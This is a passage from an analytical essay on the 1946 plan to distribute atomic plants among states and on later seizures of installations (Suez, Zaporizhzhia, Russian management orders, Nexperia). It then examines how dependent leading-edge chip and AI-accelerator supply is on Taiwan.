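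The Canadian and British delegates replied that any international cooperation requires governments to give up some sovereign rights, and that countries such as Canada and the United States would contribute the most. This was a fair answer to the complaint about sovereignty, but it did less to answer the military complaint, because the United States already had bombs and the Soviet Union was relying partly on secrecy for protection.

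### Who would answer a seizure?

The veto dispute would have affected the siting plan if a host had seized a plant. The board expected to put plants in the major powers, five of which had a veto in the Security Council. The governments most able to gain from a seizure could therefore have blocked the Council's response.

A Mexican amendment of December 1946 would have barred any government from vetoing the agency's work or obstructing its inspections. Two other disputed paragraphs would have barred a deliberate violator from using the veto to escape punishment. The Commission's Working Committee could not agree on either proposal. That same month, however, Gromyko accepted that inspection bodies could decide by majority "in appropriate cases", so the two sides were closer on everyday control than on punishment.

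In July 1946 he had proposed that states should punish violations on their own territory. That might work against a company that hid uranium from its government, but it would be useless if the government had sent soldiers into an enrichment plant. By 1948 he was insisting that only the Security Council could apply sanctions and that its permanent members must keep their veto.

General Andrew McNaughton of Canada thought the argument over the veto missed the practical difficulty. He said that if the Council had to use military sanctions against a great power, the result would be war, whether that power resisted by force or by veto. Shils agreed, and expected countries that felt endangered by a serious violation to defend themselves without waiting for the Council. He also doubted that majority voting would make punishment automatic, because members could still make deals and the violator could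 court or threaten undecided members.

This fits the siting plan well, since its main protection was the other hosts' ability to use the plants on their own soil. They could physically do that without a UN vote, but they would need some legal basis for taking over the agency's property. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission's index shows that the recommendations of December 1946 referred to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. But a government that seizes a plant within its own borders has not obviously attacked anybody. A treaty could have said in advance that such a seizure released the other hosts from their obligations. A permanent member that seized a plant could then have vetoed sanctions against itself, but its veto would not have stopped the others from rearming.

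Shils thought the Americans should have given way on the veto, even if doing so did not win over the Soviet Union. They would have lost little, at least for the siting plan, provided the treaty had settled the rights of the other hosts.

### How the talks ended

The Commission re-examined the Soviet proposals in early 1948, but its members still agreed on little beyond the principles that an agency with international staff should exercise some kind of control and that states should not possess atomic bombs. The majority reported the deadlock to the Security Council in May. That autumn the General Assembly asked the Council's five permanent members and Canada to look for a basis for agreement. According to a United Nations record of these talks, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, wanted the proposals of June 1947 considered again.

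The United Nations Security Council's *446th and 447th Meetings* (1949) records that the Commission's chairman wrote to the Council on 29 July 1949 and that the letter was on the Council's agenda on 16 September. A week later President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. From then on, any plan for distributing plants would have had to start from two nuclear-armed rivals that already had plants of their own.

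### Would an agreed distribution have worked?

Even if the delegates had agreed on quotas, spreading the plants might not have protected anyone. A state fighting a war for survival would probably use any plant it could reach, including one the Authority owned.

The board could have accepted this, because it relied on location, not legal title, to make seizure unrewarding. The objection is much more serious if a state can seize plants beyond its own borders. Shils wrote in 1948 that rapid American disarmament had left a serious imbalance of military power in Western Europe. A plant in France or the Netherlands might then have counted toward the Western quota, while Soviet planners saw it as one they could capture. A realistic distribution would have had to depend on the positions of armies as well as borders, and change when the armies moved.

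Another objection is that dispersal would have spread the means to make bombs, because each host country would have received the slowest and most expensive part of a bomb programme for free. Baruch estimated that a host that seized a working plant might have a bomb in about a year, rather than the several years it would take to start from scratch.

The best reply is that the great powers did not need an internationally owned plant to get the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China, under a new government, in 1964. The board had expected the situation to change in five to twenty years. The Soviet bomb came sooner than that, and the other three came within that span. All four countries built their bombs in national programmes, and the United States learned of the Soviet test only afterwards,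 when aircraft collected radioactive debris. For these countries, the plan would have replaced a longer route to the bomb, which others could not easily see, with a shorter one that began with the conspicuous seizure of a plant.

This reply is weaker for countries that would never have built an enrichment plant themselves, because hosting one would have given them a short route to a bomb that they otherwise lacked. Adding them as hosts would have made it harder for a country that seized its plants to outproduce the rest, but it would also have brought more governments within a year or so of a bomb. The case for dispersal is therefore strongest if the hosts are states that would probably get the bomb anyway.

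The transition was the hardest problem, because the United States already had the plants and the bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the plan would take years to reach reasonably full operation. Until then, the other countries would have had to accept controls without the protection the strategic balance was supposed to provide.

The two sides disagreed about whether disarmament should wait for control. The Soviet Union asked for a treaty requiring all bombs to be destroyed within 90 days, and it would not make this depend on a control treaty. The Americans wanted control to be working before they gave up their bombs. In a June 1948 speech to the United Nations Security Council, Gromyko accused them of wanting to begin control with raw materials, which he argued would restrict other countries while leaving American plants free to operate. He wanted inspection of mines and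 plants to start at the same time.

The Americans could point to the General Assembly's instruction to proceed in stages, and could argue that a country which destroyed its bombs first would have no way to enforce the remaining steps. But Shils called it a serious omission that they never tried to design a compressed timetable, in which each American step in giving up bombs would coincide with the start of control elsewhere. Even if the Soviet Union had refused, the offer would have shown whether the order of the steps was a real obstacle.

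Even if the Authority had taken over Oak Ridge and Hanford on the first day, much as the Soviet amendment of February 1947 demanded, the other countries would have gained only a warning of a seizure, because they would still have had no plants of their own to respond with.

A group of scientists in Chicago, and later others in the United States, suggested postponing large-scale atomic energy altogether, so that there would be no large plants to distribute or seize. Governments would still have had to agree on what to do with the existing bombs. Shils noted that the plan would also have needed a large international staff to conduct aerial surveys and watch mines for secret activity. The Soviet Union had already refused to let an international body survey its minerals, and he thought it unlikely to accept a moratorium that might seem designed to hold back its economy while opening the country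 to spies.

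## What happened when states seized plants that others owned or supervised?

Governments never created the Atomic Development Authority, so no state ever seized a plant from it. But states have taken other valuable installations from foreign owners, and Russia has captured a nuclear plant that the IAEA was already monitoring. The 1946 board expected that a seizure would be obvious and that other countries would have time to respond with plants of their own. Four cases since then give some evidence on how soon others notice a seizure, whether they agree on what it means, whether the seizer can use what it seized, how long a response takes, and whether anyone has a substitute.

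### The Suez Canal, 1956

The Suez Canal Company had its legal seat in Egypt and its head office in Paris, and the British government owned 44% of the shares. President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised it on 26 July 1956, when its concession had twelve years left. He announced the decision in a broadcast speech, so it was widely known within hours, and Egyptian officials took over the company's offices while he was still speaking.

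Governments never agreed on what the nationalisation meant. Nasser presented it as a lawful purchase of an Egyptian company and promised shareholders the last closing price on the Paris stock exchange. Britain and France called it an illegal seizure of an international waterway. The United States wanted the canal under some form of international control but did not think the nationalisation justified a war, especially while ships were still getting through.

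Ships got through because Egypt could run the canal. Most of the company's foreign pilots walked out in mid-September, and the British and French governments had expected traffic to break down without them. Egypt recruited replacements from several countries and kept the convoys moving. The canal's conversion time was close to zero, since it has no product that needs further work.

Britain and France froze Egyptian assets within days, but the rest of the response took much longer. In August, 18 of the 22 countries at a conference in London supported a plan for an international board to run the canal, but Nasser rejected it. The Security Council took up the dispute in October. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed on an attack, which Israel began on 29 October, about three months after the nationalisation. British and French troops landed a week later. They stopped almost at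 once, largely because the United States refused to support the pound, and left before the end of the year.

The attack closed the canal that Britain and France were trying to secure. Egypt sank ships in it, and it did not fully reopen until April 1957. About two-thirds of Western Europe's oil had come that way. Tankers could sail round Africa, but the voyage was much longer and there were too few of them to carry the same amount. Syrian saboteurs also blew up pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq. Britain rationed petrol for five months. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, and it has run the canal ever since.

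### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, 2022

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine resembles the plants proposed in 1946 more closely than a canal does. It has six reactors and supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity before the war. The Ukrainian state company Energoatom owned it, and the IAEA monitored its nuclear material. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022, after a night of fighting that people around the world could watch through the plant's cameras. The UN Security Council met the same day.

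Russia had clearly taken the plant, but the two sides disputed who had the right to it. Russia said its forces were protecting the site, and in October 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered a Russian state company to take over the plant as federal property. The IAEA still treated it as Ukrainian, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 99 to 9, with 60 abstentions, to call for its return to Ukraine.

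International inspectors took almost six months to get into the Zaporizhzhia plant after Russian troops seized it. Energoatom at first opposed a visit under Russian occupation because it thought one might make the occupation look legitimate, and the IAEA needed both armies to let its convoy across the front line. The team arrived on 1 September 2022, and the agency has kept staff there since. They could report damage, power cuts and military vehicles in the turbine halls, but they could not make the Russian troops leave, and the agency generally avoided stating which side had fired on the plant. The board of 1946 thought that the Authority's staff inside a plant would make a seizure obvious. The seizure of Zaporizhzhia was obvious without international staff there, and their later presence did not settle the argument about attacks on the site.

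Russia gained a plant that it could hardly use. The reactors kept supplying the Ukrainian grid for some months after the capture, while Ukrainian staff worked under armed guard. The last reactor stopped generating in September 2022, and none generated power in the following three years. Many of the trained staff had left. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water. The plant also still needed outside electricity to cool its fuel, and the fighting often cut the lines that carried it.

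Yet the capture hurt Ukraine by depriving it of the plant's electricity. Ukraine had three other nuclear power stations, and engineers connected its grid to the European one less than two weeks after the capture, but it still had severe shortages once Russia began bombing the grid in October. The strategic balance of 1946 was meant to deal with a seizer that wanted a plant's product, and it offers less protection against one that is satisfied with depriving its enemy of that product.

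Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant shows little about how fast a state could use a seized plant to make weapons. Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it did not need the plutonium in the plant's used fuel.

### Russia's "temporary management" orders, from 2023

On 25 April 2023 Putin signed a decree allowing the Russian state to manage property of companies from "unfriendly" countries. It applied at once to the Russian power companies of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July he added the Russian businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Carlsberg had found a buyer for its Russian business only weeks before.

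The government published these orders immediately, so the owners learned of them on the same day as everyone else. The orders were mild in legal form, since the foreign companies still owned their shares on paper and the Russian state property agency only voted them, but Carlsberg's chief executive said that Russia had stolen the business. Russian officials described the orders as an answer to Western seizures of Russian property. They had a loose precedent in Germany, which had put the German subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft under state trusteeship in 2022.

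Russia's "temporary" seizures ended in different ways. Russia lifted the order on Danone's business in March 2024, and Danone sold it to a Russian buyer soon afterwards. Carlsberg sold its Russian breweries in December 2024 to a company partly owned by two of their Russian managers. In April 2024, Putin handed the Russian subsidiary of Ariston, an Italian heating company, to a Gazprom company, and Ariston got it back eleven months later. When an order was issued, an observer could not have known whether it would end in a forced sale or a return.

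Russia had little trouble using the plants it seized, because the power stations and breweries had local workers, local customers and mostly local supplies. The owners could withdraw mainly intellectual property, as Carlsberg did in October 2023 when it cancelled its former subsidiary's licences for its international brands. Fortum started arbitration against Russia in early 2024. The European Union gave itself the power to sanction people who benefited from such takeovers in December 2023, nearly eight months after the first takeover order. There was little urgency because the companies had plants in other countries and the seizures caused no shortages of beer or yoghurt outside Russia.

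### Nexperia: the Dutch order and China's answer

The Nexperia case is the most useful of the four for thinking about chip plants, though its products are far simpler than AI accelerators. The company, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes chips for jobs such as controlling the current in a car's windows or brakes, and ships more than 110 billion products a year. It grew out of the chip business of the Dutch electronics firm Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority of it in 2019.

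Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and sent them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines to be cut into chips, packaged and tested, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70% of shipments came from one plant, at Dongguan in southern China. That plant could not work without European wafers, and the wafers were of little use to carmakers until they were packaged. The Dutch government regarded this mutual dependence as good for Europe's security of supply and wanted to keep it.

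The Dutch economics minister, Karremans, told parliament that on 18 September 2025 his ministry received reports that money, technology and know-how were improperly going to a foreign company controlled by Zhang Xuezheng, who ran Nexperia and controlled Wingtech. The ministry also received reports of advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites (Karremans 2025, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*). On 30 September Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. For a year, the company would need the government's permission to relocate parts of the business or dismiss executives, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025).

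The next day several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate. The court suspended Zhang Xuezheng on 2 October. After a hearing it also appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator.

The Dutch told Britain, Germany, the United States and China about the order on the day they issued it. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs kept it from the public because the case was commercially sensitive, and published a statement only on 12 October, after others had revealed the order. The board of 1946 wanted a signal dramatic enough to move public opinion, but a state that acts through a legal order can delay that signal, at least for a while.

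The two sides also disagreed about whether this was a seizure. Karremans denied taking control and compared his role to that of a supervisor who could block harmful decisions. The court maintained that Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares and had only temporarily lost most of its votes. Both statements were legally accurate, but Wingtech could no longer run its subsidiary, and from its point of view, control is the main thing an owner loses in a seizure.

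The motive was also disputed. In June, American officials told the Dutch that keeping Zhang Xuezheng as chief executive could shut Nexperia out of the US market, according to court papers reported in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September, a day before the Dutch order, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Wingtech. Understandably, many in China thought the Dutch were acting for Washington. The ministry's explanation may still be true. In the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the judges found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions, so American pressure may have helped cause the behaviour that alarmed the Dutch.

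China responded four days after the Dutch order. On 4 October its commerce ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. The Dutch public did not hear of the order for another eight days. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, reported for the state newspaper *China Daily* that Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October.

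Karremans later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that officials had considered various scenarios beforehand and had designed the order to leave normal production and exports alone. But the Dutch could not promise that others would do the same. A Chinese professor of international relations remarked in Reuters' *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again?* (2025), "They only took over an office building." This is a bit unfair, because the headquarters also controlled the European wafer plants, which gave it a way to retaliate, but it is right about Dongguan, where the local managers stayed with Wingtech.

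### What the shortage did to carmakers

Most of Nexperia's chips cost less than a cent, but a car cannot leave the factory without them. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* reviewed about 100 dismantled vehicles and found dozens to hundreds of Nexperia's chips in every one.

Honda suffered most visibly. In November 2025 it built 53,646 vehicles in North America, 61% fewer than the 137,161 it built a year earlier. Jiji Press' *Honda to Cut Production in Japan, China due to Chip Shortage* (2025) attributes the North American cuts in October and November to the shortage of Nexperia's chips, and reports further stoppages in Japan and China into January. According to WardsAuto, Honda's finance chief put the loss in North America at 110,000 vehicles, about 3% of the worldwide sales the company had expected for the financial year. Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers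 Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) gives the estimated cost of the semiconductor shortages as 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion.

DigiTimes reported that Nissan's plant in Kyushu cut output by 900 cars in one week and planned to cut another 1,400 the next. Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, was buying about €200 million of Nexperia's products a year and had too few alternatives ready. It reduced hours or put people on leave at three plants, affecting 300 to 400 of 1,300 employees at Salzgitter, about 650 of 2,500 at Ansbach, and about 2,500 of 3,300 at Braga in Portugal.

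S&P Global judged the effects on the whole industry up to 4 November to be modest. Honda's figures are consistent with this, partly because its worst losses came later and partly because companies had prepared very differently. Toyota has had its suppliers keep several months' stock of chips since the 2011 earthquake in Japan, while other carmakers had assumed that such cheap chips would always be available.

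Other companies make similar chips, but suppliers often solder Nexperia's chips directly onto larger components, and carmakers have to test any replacement before relying on it, because parts that look identical may behave differently in a vehicle. Reuters reported that testing and approval might take up to a year for Hella, a German maker of car lights and electronics. A replacement that hasn't been approved is therefore little help in the first months, when a customer needs it most.

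Most of this harm fell on companies that had no part in the dispute, and it gave other governments a reason to intervene. China began to allow some exports again after President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October. Reuters reported that this came days before Bosch and three other German suppliers would have had to halt some production. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls China's measures a show of goodwill and the suspension a constructive step in return.

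### How Nexperia split in two

The chain did not recover then, because the Dutch order had been only part of the problem. The court's measures remained in force, and the two halves of the company no longer trusted each other. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and found that the rift had severely disrupted production.

Each half started to build the step it was missing. The Chinese unit found Chinese wafer suppliers and in March 2026, about five months after the cut-off, announced small batches of chips made on larger, 12-inch wafers. Ren (2026) reported in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*, written for a Chinese state website, that by August the unit's chief executive was claiming that nearly 100% of its chip production was local. This claim was probably too optimistic. A month later the head of the unit told Yicai Global that it had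 only reached risk production, the trial stage before full output, in July and August, and that its three main product lines would have a complete domestic supply chain by the end of the year.

Its output also suggests a partial recovery. The unit reported shipping over 40 billion chips in eleven months, but if Dongguan used to account for 70% of 110 billion a year, it would normally have shipped about 70 billion in that time.

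The Dutch-run half of Nexperia, by contrast, expanded its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines in stages during 2026 and turned to outside manufacturers for more packaging. A Dutch state-backed lender helped with a $60 million loan, according to Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders*.

The Dutch government intervened partly to preserve a mutual dependence, and a year later both sides were well on the way to ending it. Each side could stop the other's production, but doing so gave the other a strong reason to find a way round it. For simple chips, with many wafer makers already in China, this took between five months and a little over a year. These times are very weak evidence about leading-edge chips, which far fewer companies can make.

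The dispute that split the factories has also led each side to sue in its own country. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the restoration of its control, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In August Wingtech announced that the court had frozen assets worth 2.1 billion yuan. In November Nexperia told Wingtech that it was suing in Amsterdam for $2 billion, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Nexperia alleged that Wingtech and the Chinese units had built a competing supply chain.

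On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports possible fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. It also said the court-appointed officials had proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outside investors, and called this expropriation. The officials denied currently trying to divide the company.

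Neither side has gained so far. Nexperia's revenue held steady at $2.04 billion in 2025, but Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries. Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year before, and it went from a profit of 1.5 billion yuan to a loss of 623 million.

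### What the cases can and can't tell us about the 1946 plan

The board was mostly right about visibility. Other governments knew of all four seizures within a day, although the Dutch public found out later. These cases involve some selection bias, since a takeover that stayed secret would not be among them.

The board was too hopeful if it thought that everyone would agree on what an obvious seizure meant. Egypt, Russia and the Netherlands each had a legal description ready for their actions, and in the two cases that involved management orders and court measures, the foreign owner kept its shares. An international authority could reduce this problem with a treaty that defined seizure in advance, but none of these owners had one.

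Response times ranged from four days to about eight months. China was fastest, probably because it could act alone and already had export controls in place. Britain and France spent three months on conferences and military preparations, and the European Union needed its members to agree. In the three-host model, if the response took eight months instead of two, the seizer's largest lead would grow from 2 units to 8, and the others would catch up in month 28 instead of month 16. Governments would presumably respond faster to the seizure of a bomb plant than of a brewery, so this result is more a warning that joint decisions can be slow than a forecast.

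Whether a state could use a plant it had seized depended mainly on what the plant needed from outside. Egypt needed pilots for the Suez Canal and could hire them. The breweries Russia seized needed little that Russia lacked, but the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant needed cooling water, secure power lines and trained staff during a war. The Dutch government could supervise Nexperia's headquarters but could not make the company's Dongguan factory package chips.

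These cases don't test the full 1946 plan, because no international authority owned any of the installations and no group of countries had matching plants on their own soil that they could take over in response. The cases also can't show how often fear of a response has prevented a seizure, because they include only seizures that went ahead.

| Case | When others saw it | Dispute over its meaning | Use to the seizer | Response | Substitutes |
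|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal, 1956 | Within hours | Lawful nationalisation or illegal seizure | Worked at once, until the war closed it | Asset freezes within days, attack after 3 months | Route round Africa, but too few tankers |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | During the attack | Capture clear, ownership disputed | No power production for three years from September 2022, but Ukraine lost the output | UN meeting the same day, inspectors on site after 6 months | Other power stations and imports, not always enough |
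| Russian management orders, from 2023 | Same day | Temporary management or theft | Mostly normal operation, without some brands | Brand licences cancelled within months, EU sanctions power after 8 months | Owners' plants elsewhere; little shortage abroad |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Governments the same day, the public after 12 days | Supervision or expropriation | Headquarters and European plants, but not the Chinese ones | Chinese export ban after 4 days | Rival chips, after months of testing |

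## How exposed is leading-edge chip supply to an attack on Taiwan?

In late 2026, most of the world's leading-edge chips come from Taiwan, and nearly all of the best AI accelerators go through a factory there at some stage. TSMC makes some AI chips in Arizona, but it still flies them to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan's power stations run mainly on imported fuel, so China could stop this production by blocking fuel shipments, without capturing or damaging a fab.

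### Where companies make leading-edge chips

TSMC's newest process in volume production is its 2-nanometre process. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it had entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025 at two Taiwanese sites, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. He said production started in Taiwan because a new process needs the fab to work closely with the company's researchers. TSMC would therefore probably start each new process in Taiwan even without any law on the matter.

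TSMC still earns most of its wafer revenue from its older leading-edge processes. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese version of the company's October 2026 call with analysts, the 3-nanometre process brought in 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, the 5-nanometre process 28%, and the newer 2-nanometre process 8%. Leading-edge wafers therefore accounted for 69% of wafer revenue, but a smaller share of the wafers themselves, because newer ones cost more.

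TSMC's first fab in Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips with a refinement of the 5-nanometre process. It entered volume production in late 2024, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By October 2026 TSMC was installing machines in a second Arizona fab, which should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that TSMC will start moving machines into a third fab in September 2027 and is preparing the ground for a fourth. Its first fab in Japan makes older, specialised chips, as will the one it is building in Germany. A second Japanese fab is due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2028.

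Samsung makes 2-nanometre chips in South Korea and has been equipping a plant in Taylor, Texas, to make them too. Intel's most advanced process, 18A, competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Intel runs it in Arizona, so far mostly to make its own processors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reports that the first of these processors became widely available in January 2026, and that Intel's yields should reach the industry's normal level in early 2027. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state funding, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in Hokkaido in 2025 and plans volume production in 2027.

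SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls. It makes 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, which must print the finest layers in several passes. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a chip from a newer SMIC process. TechInsights judged this process more advanced than SMIC's 7-nanometre process but less advanced than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

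| Company and place | Leading-edge processes in volume production | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 2, 3 and 5 nm | 1.4 nm in 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm | 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Japan | None | 3 nm in 2028 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 to 5 nm | 2 nm in Texas |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A | Normal yields in early 2027 |
| Rapidus, Japan | None | 2 nm in 2027 |
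| SMIC, China | None at 5 nm or below by TechInsights' standard | Further refinement without EUV |

### Taiwan's share of each step

A 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity in 2019 to make logic chips with processes below 10 nanometres. Politicians and journalists often cite this as the share of the world's most advanced chips that Taiwan makes. The same organisations later estimated Taiwan's share of that capacity in 2022 at 69%, with South Korea holding the rest.

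Both figures include 7-nanometre fabs, which are no longer leading-edge, and both measure capacity rather than sales. Samsung has struggled to fill its most advanced fabs, so Taiwan's share of output is probably higher than its share of capacity. Intel and the Arizona fab have since added some American production, but TSMC has also expanded a great deal in Taiwan.

Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that about 3.5% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity would be in America by the end of 2025, according to The Economist's *Why Trump's MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan*. TSMC has enlarged its American plans since then, but in late 2026 it still has only one fab in production there, so well over 90% of its leading-edge capacity is almost certainly still in Taiwan.

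AI accelerators depend on TSMC more than leading-edge chips in general do. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon all have TSMC make their main accelerators. The main exception is Huawei, which uses SMIC. Samsung and Intel have won little of this business. Accelerators brought in only a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so the loss of Taiwan would also reduce the supply of chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. The Arizona fab can make dies for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which uses a 4-nanometre process. But the newer Rubin generation uses a 3-nanometre process, and TSMC can make those dies only in Taiwan until the second Arizona fab opens.

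Advanced packaging is the most concentrated step. According to Tom's Hardware, all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the method that joins the dies to their memory, is in Taiwan. Other companies have their own packaging methods, but the leading accelerators use CoWoS, and it is in short supply. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method, Intel's EMIB-T, because it might meet some of the demand.

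High-bandwidth memory is much less exposed. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix earned 57% of global revenue from it in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The two Korean companies make theirs mainly in South Korea, and Micron uses plants in Taiwan and Japan. The memory also has a link to Taiwan through the base die, a logic chip that sits under each stack and controls it. TSMC lists base dies among the products that need its 3-nanometre process.

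An accelerator needs all these parts, so without stocks to draw on, output would fall to the level that the scarcest part allows. Suppose that, without Taiwan, there would still be enough dies for 10% of normal accelerator output, enough memory for 80%, and no packaging. These numbers are invented but probably not far from the truth. Output would fall to zero, and doubling the supply of dies outside Taiwan would not change that. Adding enough packaging for 15% of normal output would raise output to 10%, or to 15% if the supply of dies were also doubled.

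### Arizona chips still need packaging in Taiwan

The first NVIDIA GB300 accelerator dies came out of TSMC's Arizona fab in July 2026. Saleem (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the dies had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before other companies could build them into servers. Two of those companies, Foxconn and Wistron, have set up server assembly in Texas, so the chips may cross the Pacific twice between American factories.

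In January, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona. The plant would offer CoWoS, and TrendForce reports that the company's target for having it is 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, could supply advanced packaging sooner from a large plant it is building in Peoria, near TSMC's fabs. In June, TSMC signed a 10-year agreement to buy advanced packaging and testing there. The companies' joint statement (Amkor, 2026) gives no starting date, but LaPedus, in *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership*, expects advanced packages from the plant in early 2028.

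For at least another year, the Arizona fabs will add to the supply of dies without making the United States less dependent on Taiwan for finished accelerators. The fabs would still be useful after an attack, since a company with a stock of dies could start shipping accelerators as soon as it found somewhere to package them. But no one has shown that Amkor or Intel could take over CoWoS packaging quickly, and a designer would probably have to redesign and retest a product to use a different packaging method.

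### Taiwan's rule on exporting technology

Taiwan's government wants TSMC's most advanced production to stay on the island. It reviews large investments abroad, and a 2025 amendment to its industrial innovation law gave it firmer grounds to refuse those that might harm national security. Officials had long applied a rule of thumb called N-1 that required fabs abroad to be at least one generation behind the newest process at home. In late 2025, officials at the National Science and Technology Council described a stricter version, N-2, with a gap of two generations.

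How strict this rule is depends on what counts as a generation. When the second Arizona fab starts making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, TSMC's most advanced processes in Taiwan should be 2-nanometre and a successor called A16. If A16 is a new generation, the fab will be two generations behind and will comply. But TSMC treats A16 as part of the 2-nanometre family, which would put the fab only one generation behind.

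TSMC's plans for 2028 are harder to reconcile with the rule. Saleem reports that the company intends to bring both the 2-nanometre process and A16 to America by then. It expects to start volume production of the next process, A14, in Taiwan the same year. A16 would then be one generation behind on either count, so TSMC would have to delay it in Arizona or Taiwan's government would have to relax the rule.

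### The US–Taiwan terms of 2026

The United States has pushed in the opposite direction. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026) summarises a deal the United States and Taiwan made on 15 January 2026. Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms that Taiwan would also get preferential treatment under Section 232, the law that lets a president tax imports on national security grounds.

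According to Baker McKenzie, that preference is a quota. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the Section 232 tariff. After the fab opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times what the company makes in America. To keep the larger allowance, the company would have to start building another fab.

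At the later limit, a company would make 40% of the wafers for its American customers in the United States, or 10,000 of every 25,000. American officials have also used 40% as a target, but for something much larger. In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, while SemiWiki describes the target as up to 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor capacity. Lutnick had suggested in September 2025 that the two countries should each make half of the chips that America needs. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, refused that split, and in February 2026 she called moving 40% impossible.

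The tariffs meant to enforce all this have been uncertain this year. The US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs, and the administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act, investigating 16 trading partners for excess capacity (應, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*, 2026). In July it imposed a 10% duty on some Taiwanese goods, which Cheng described as provisional (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026). By late November Taiwan's government was confident that the agreed 15% rate would hold, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

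The broad chip tariff, which gives the quotas their value, had still not appeared in June. Cheng wanted the quotas and a list of exemptions settled first and said the later the tariff came, the better, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

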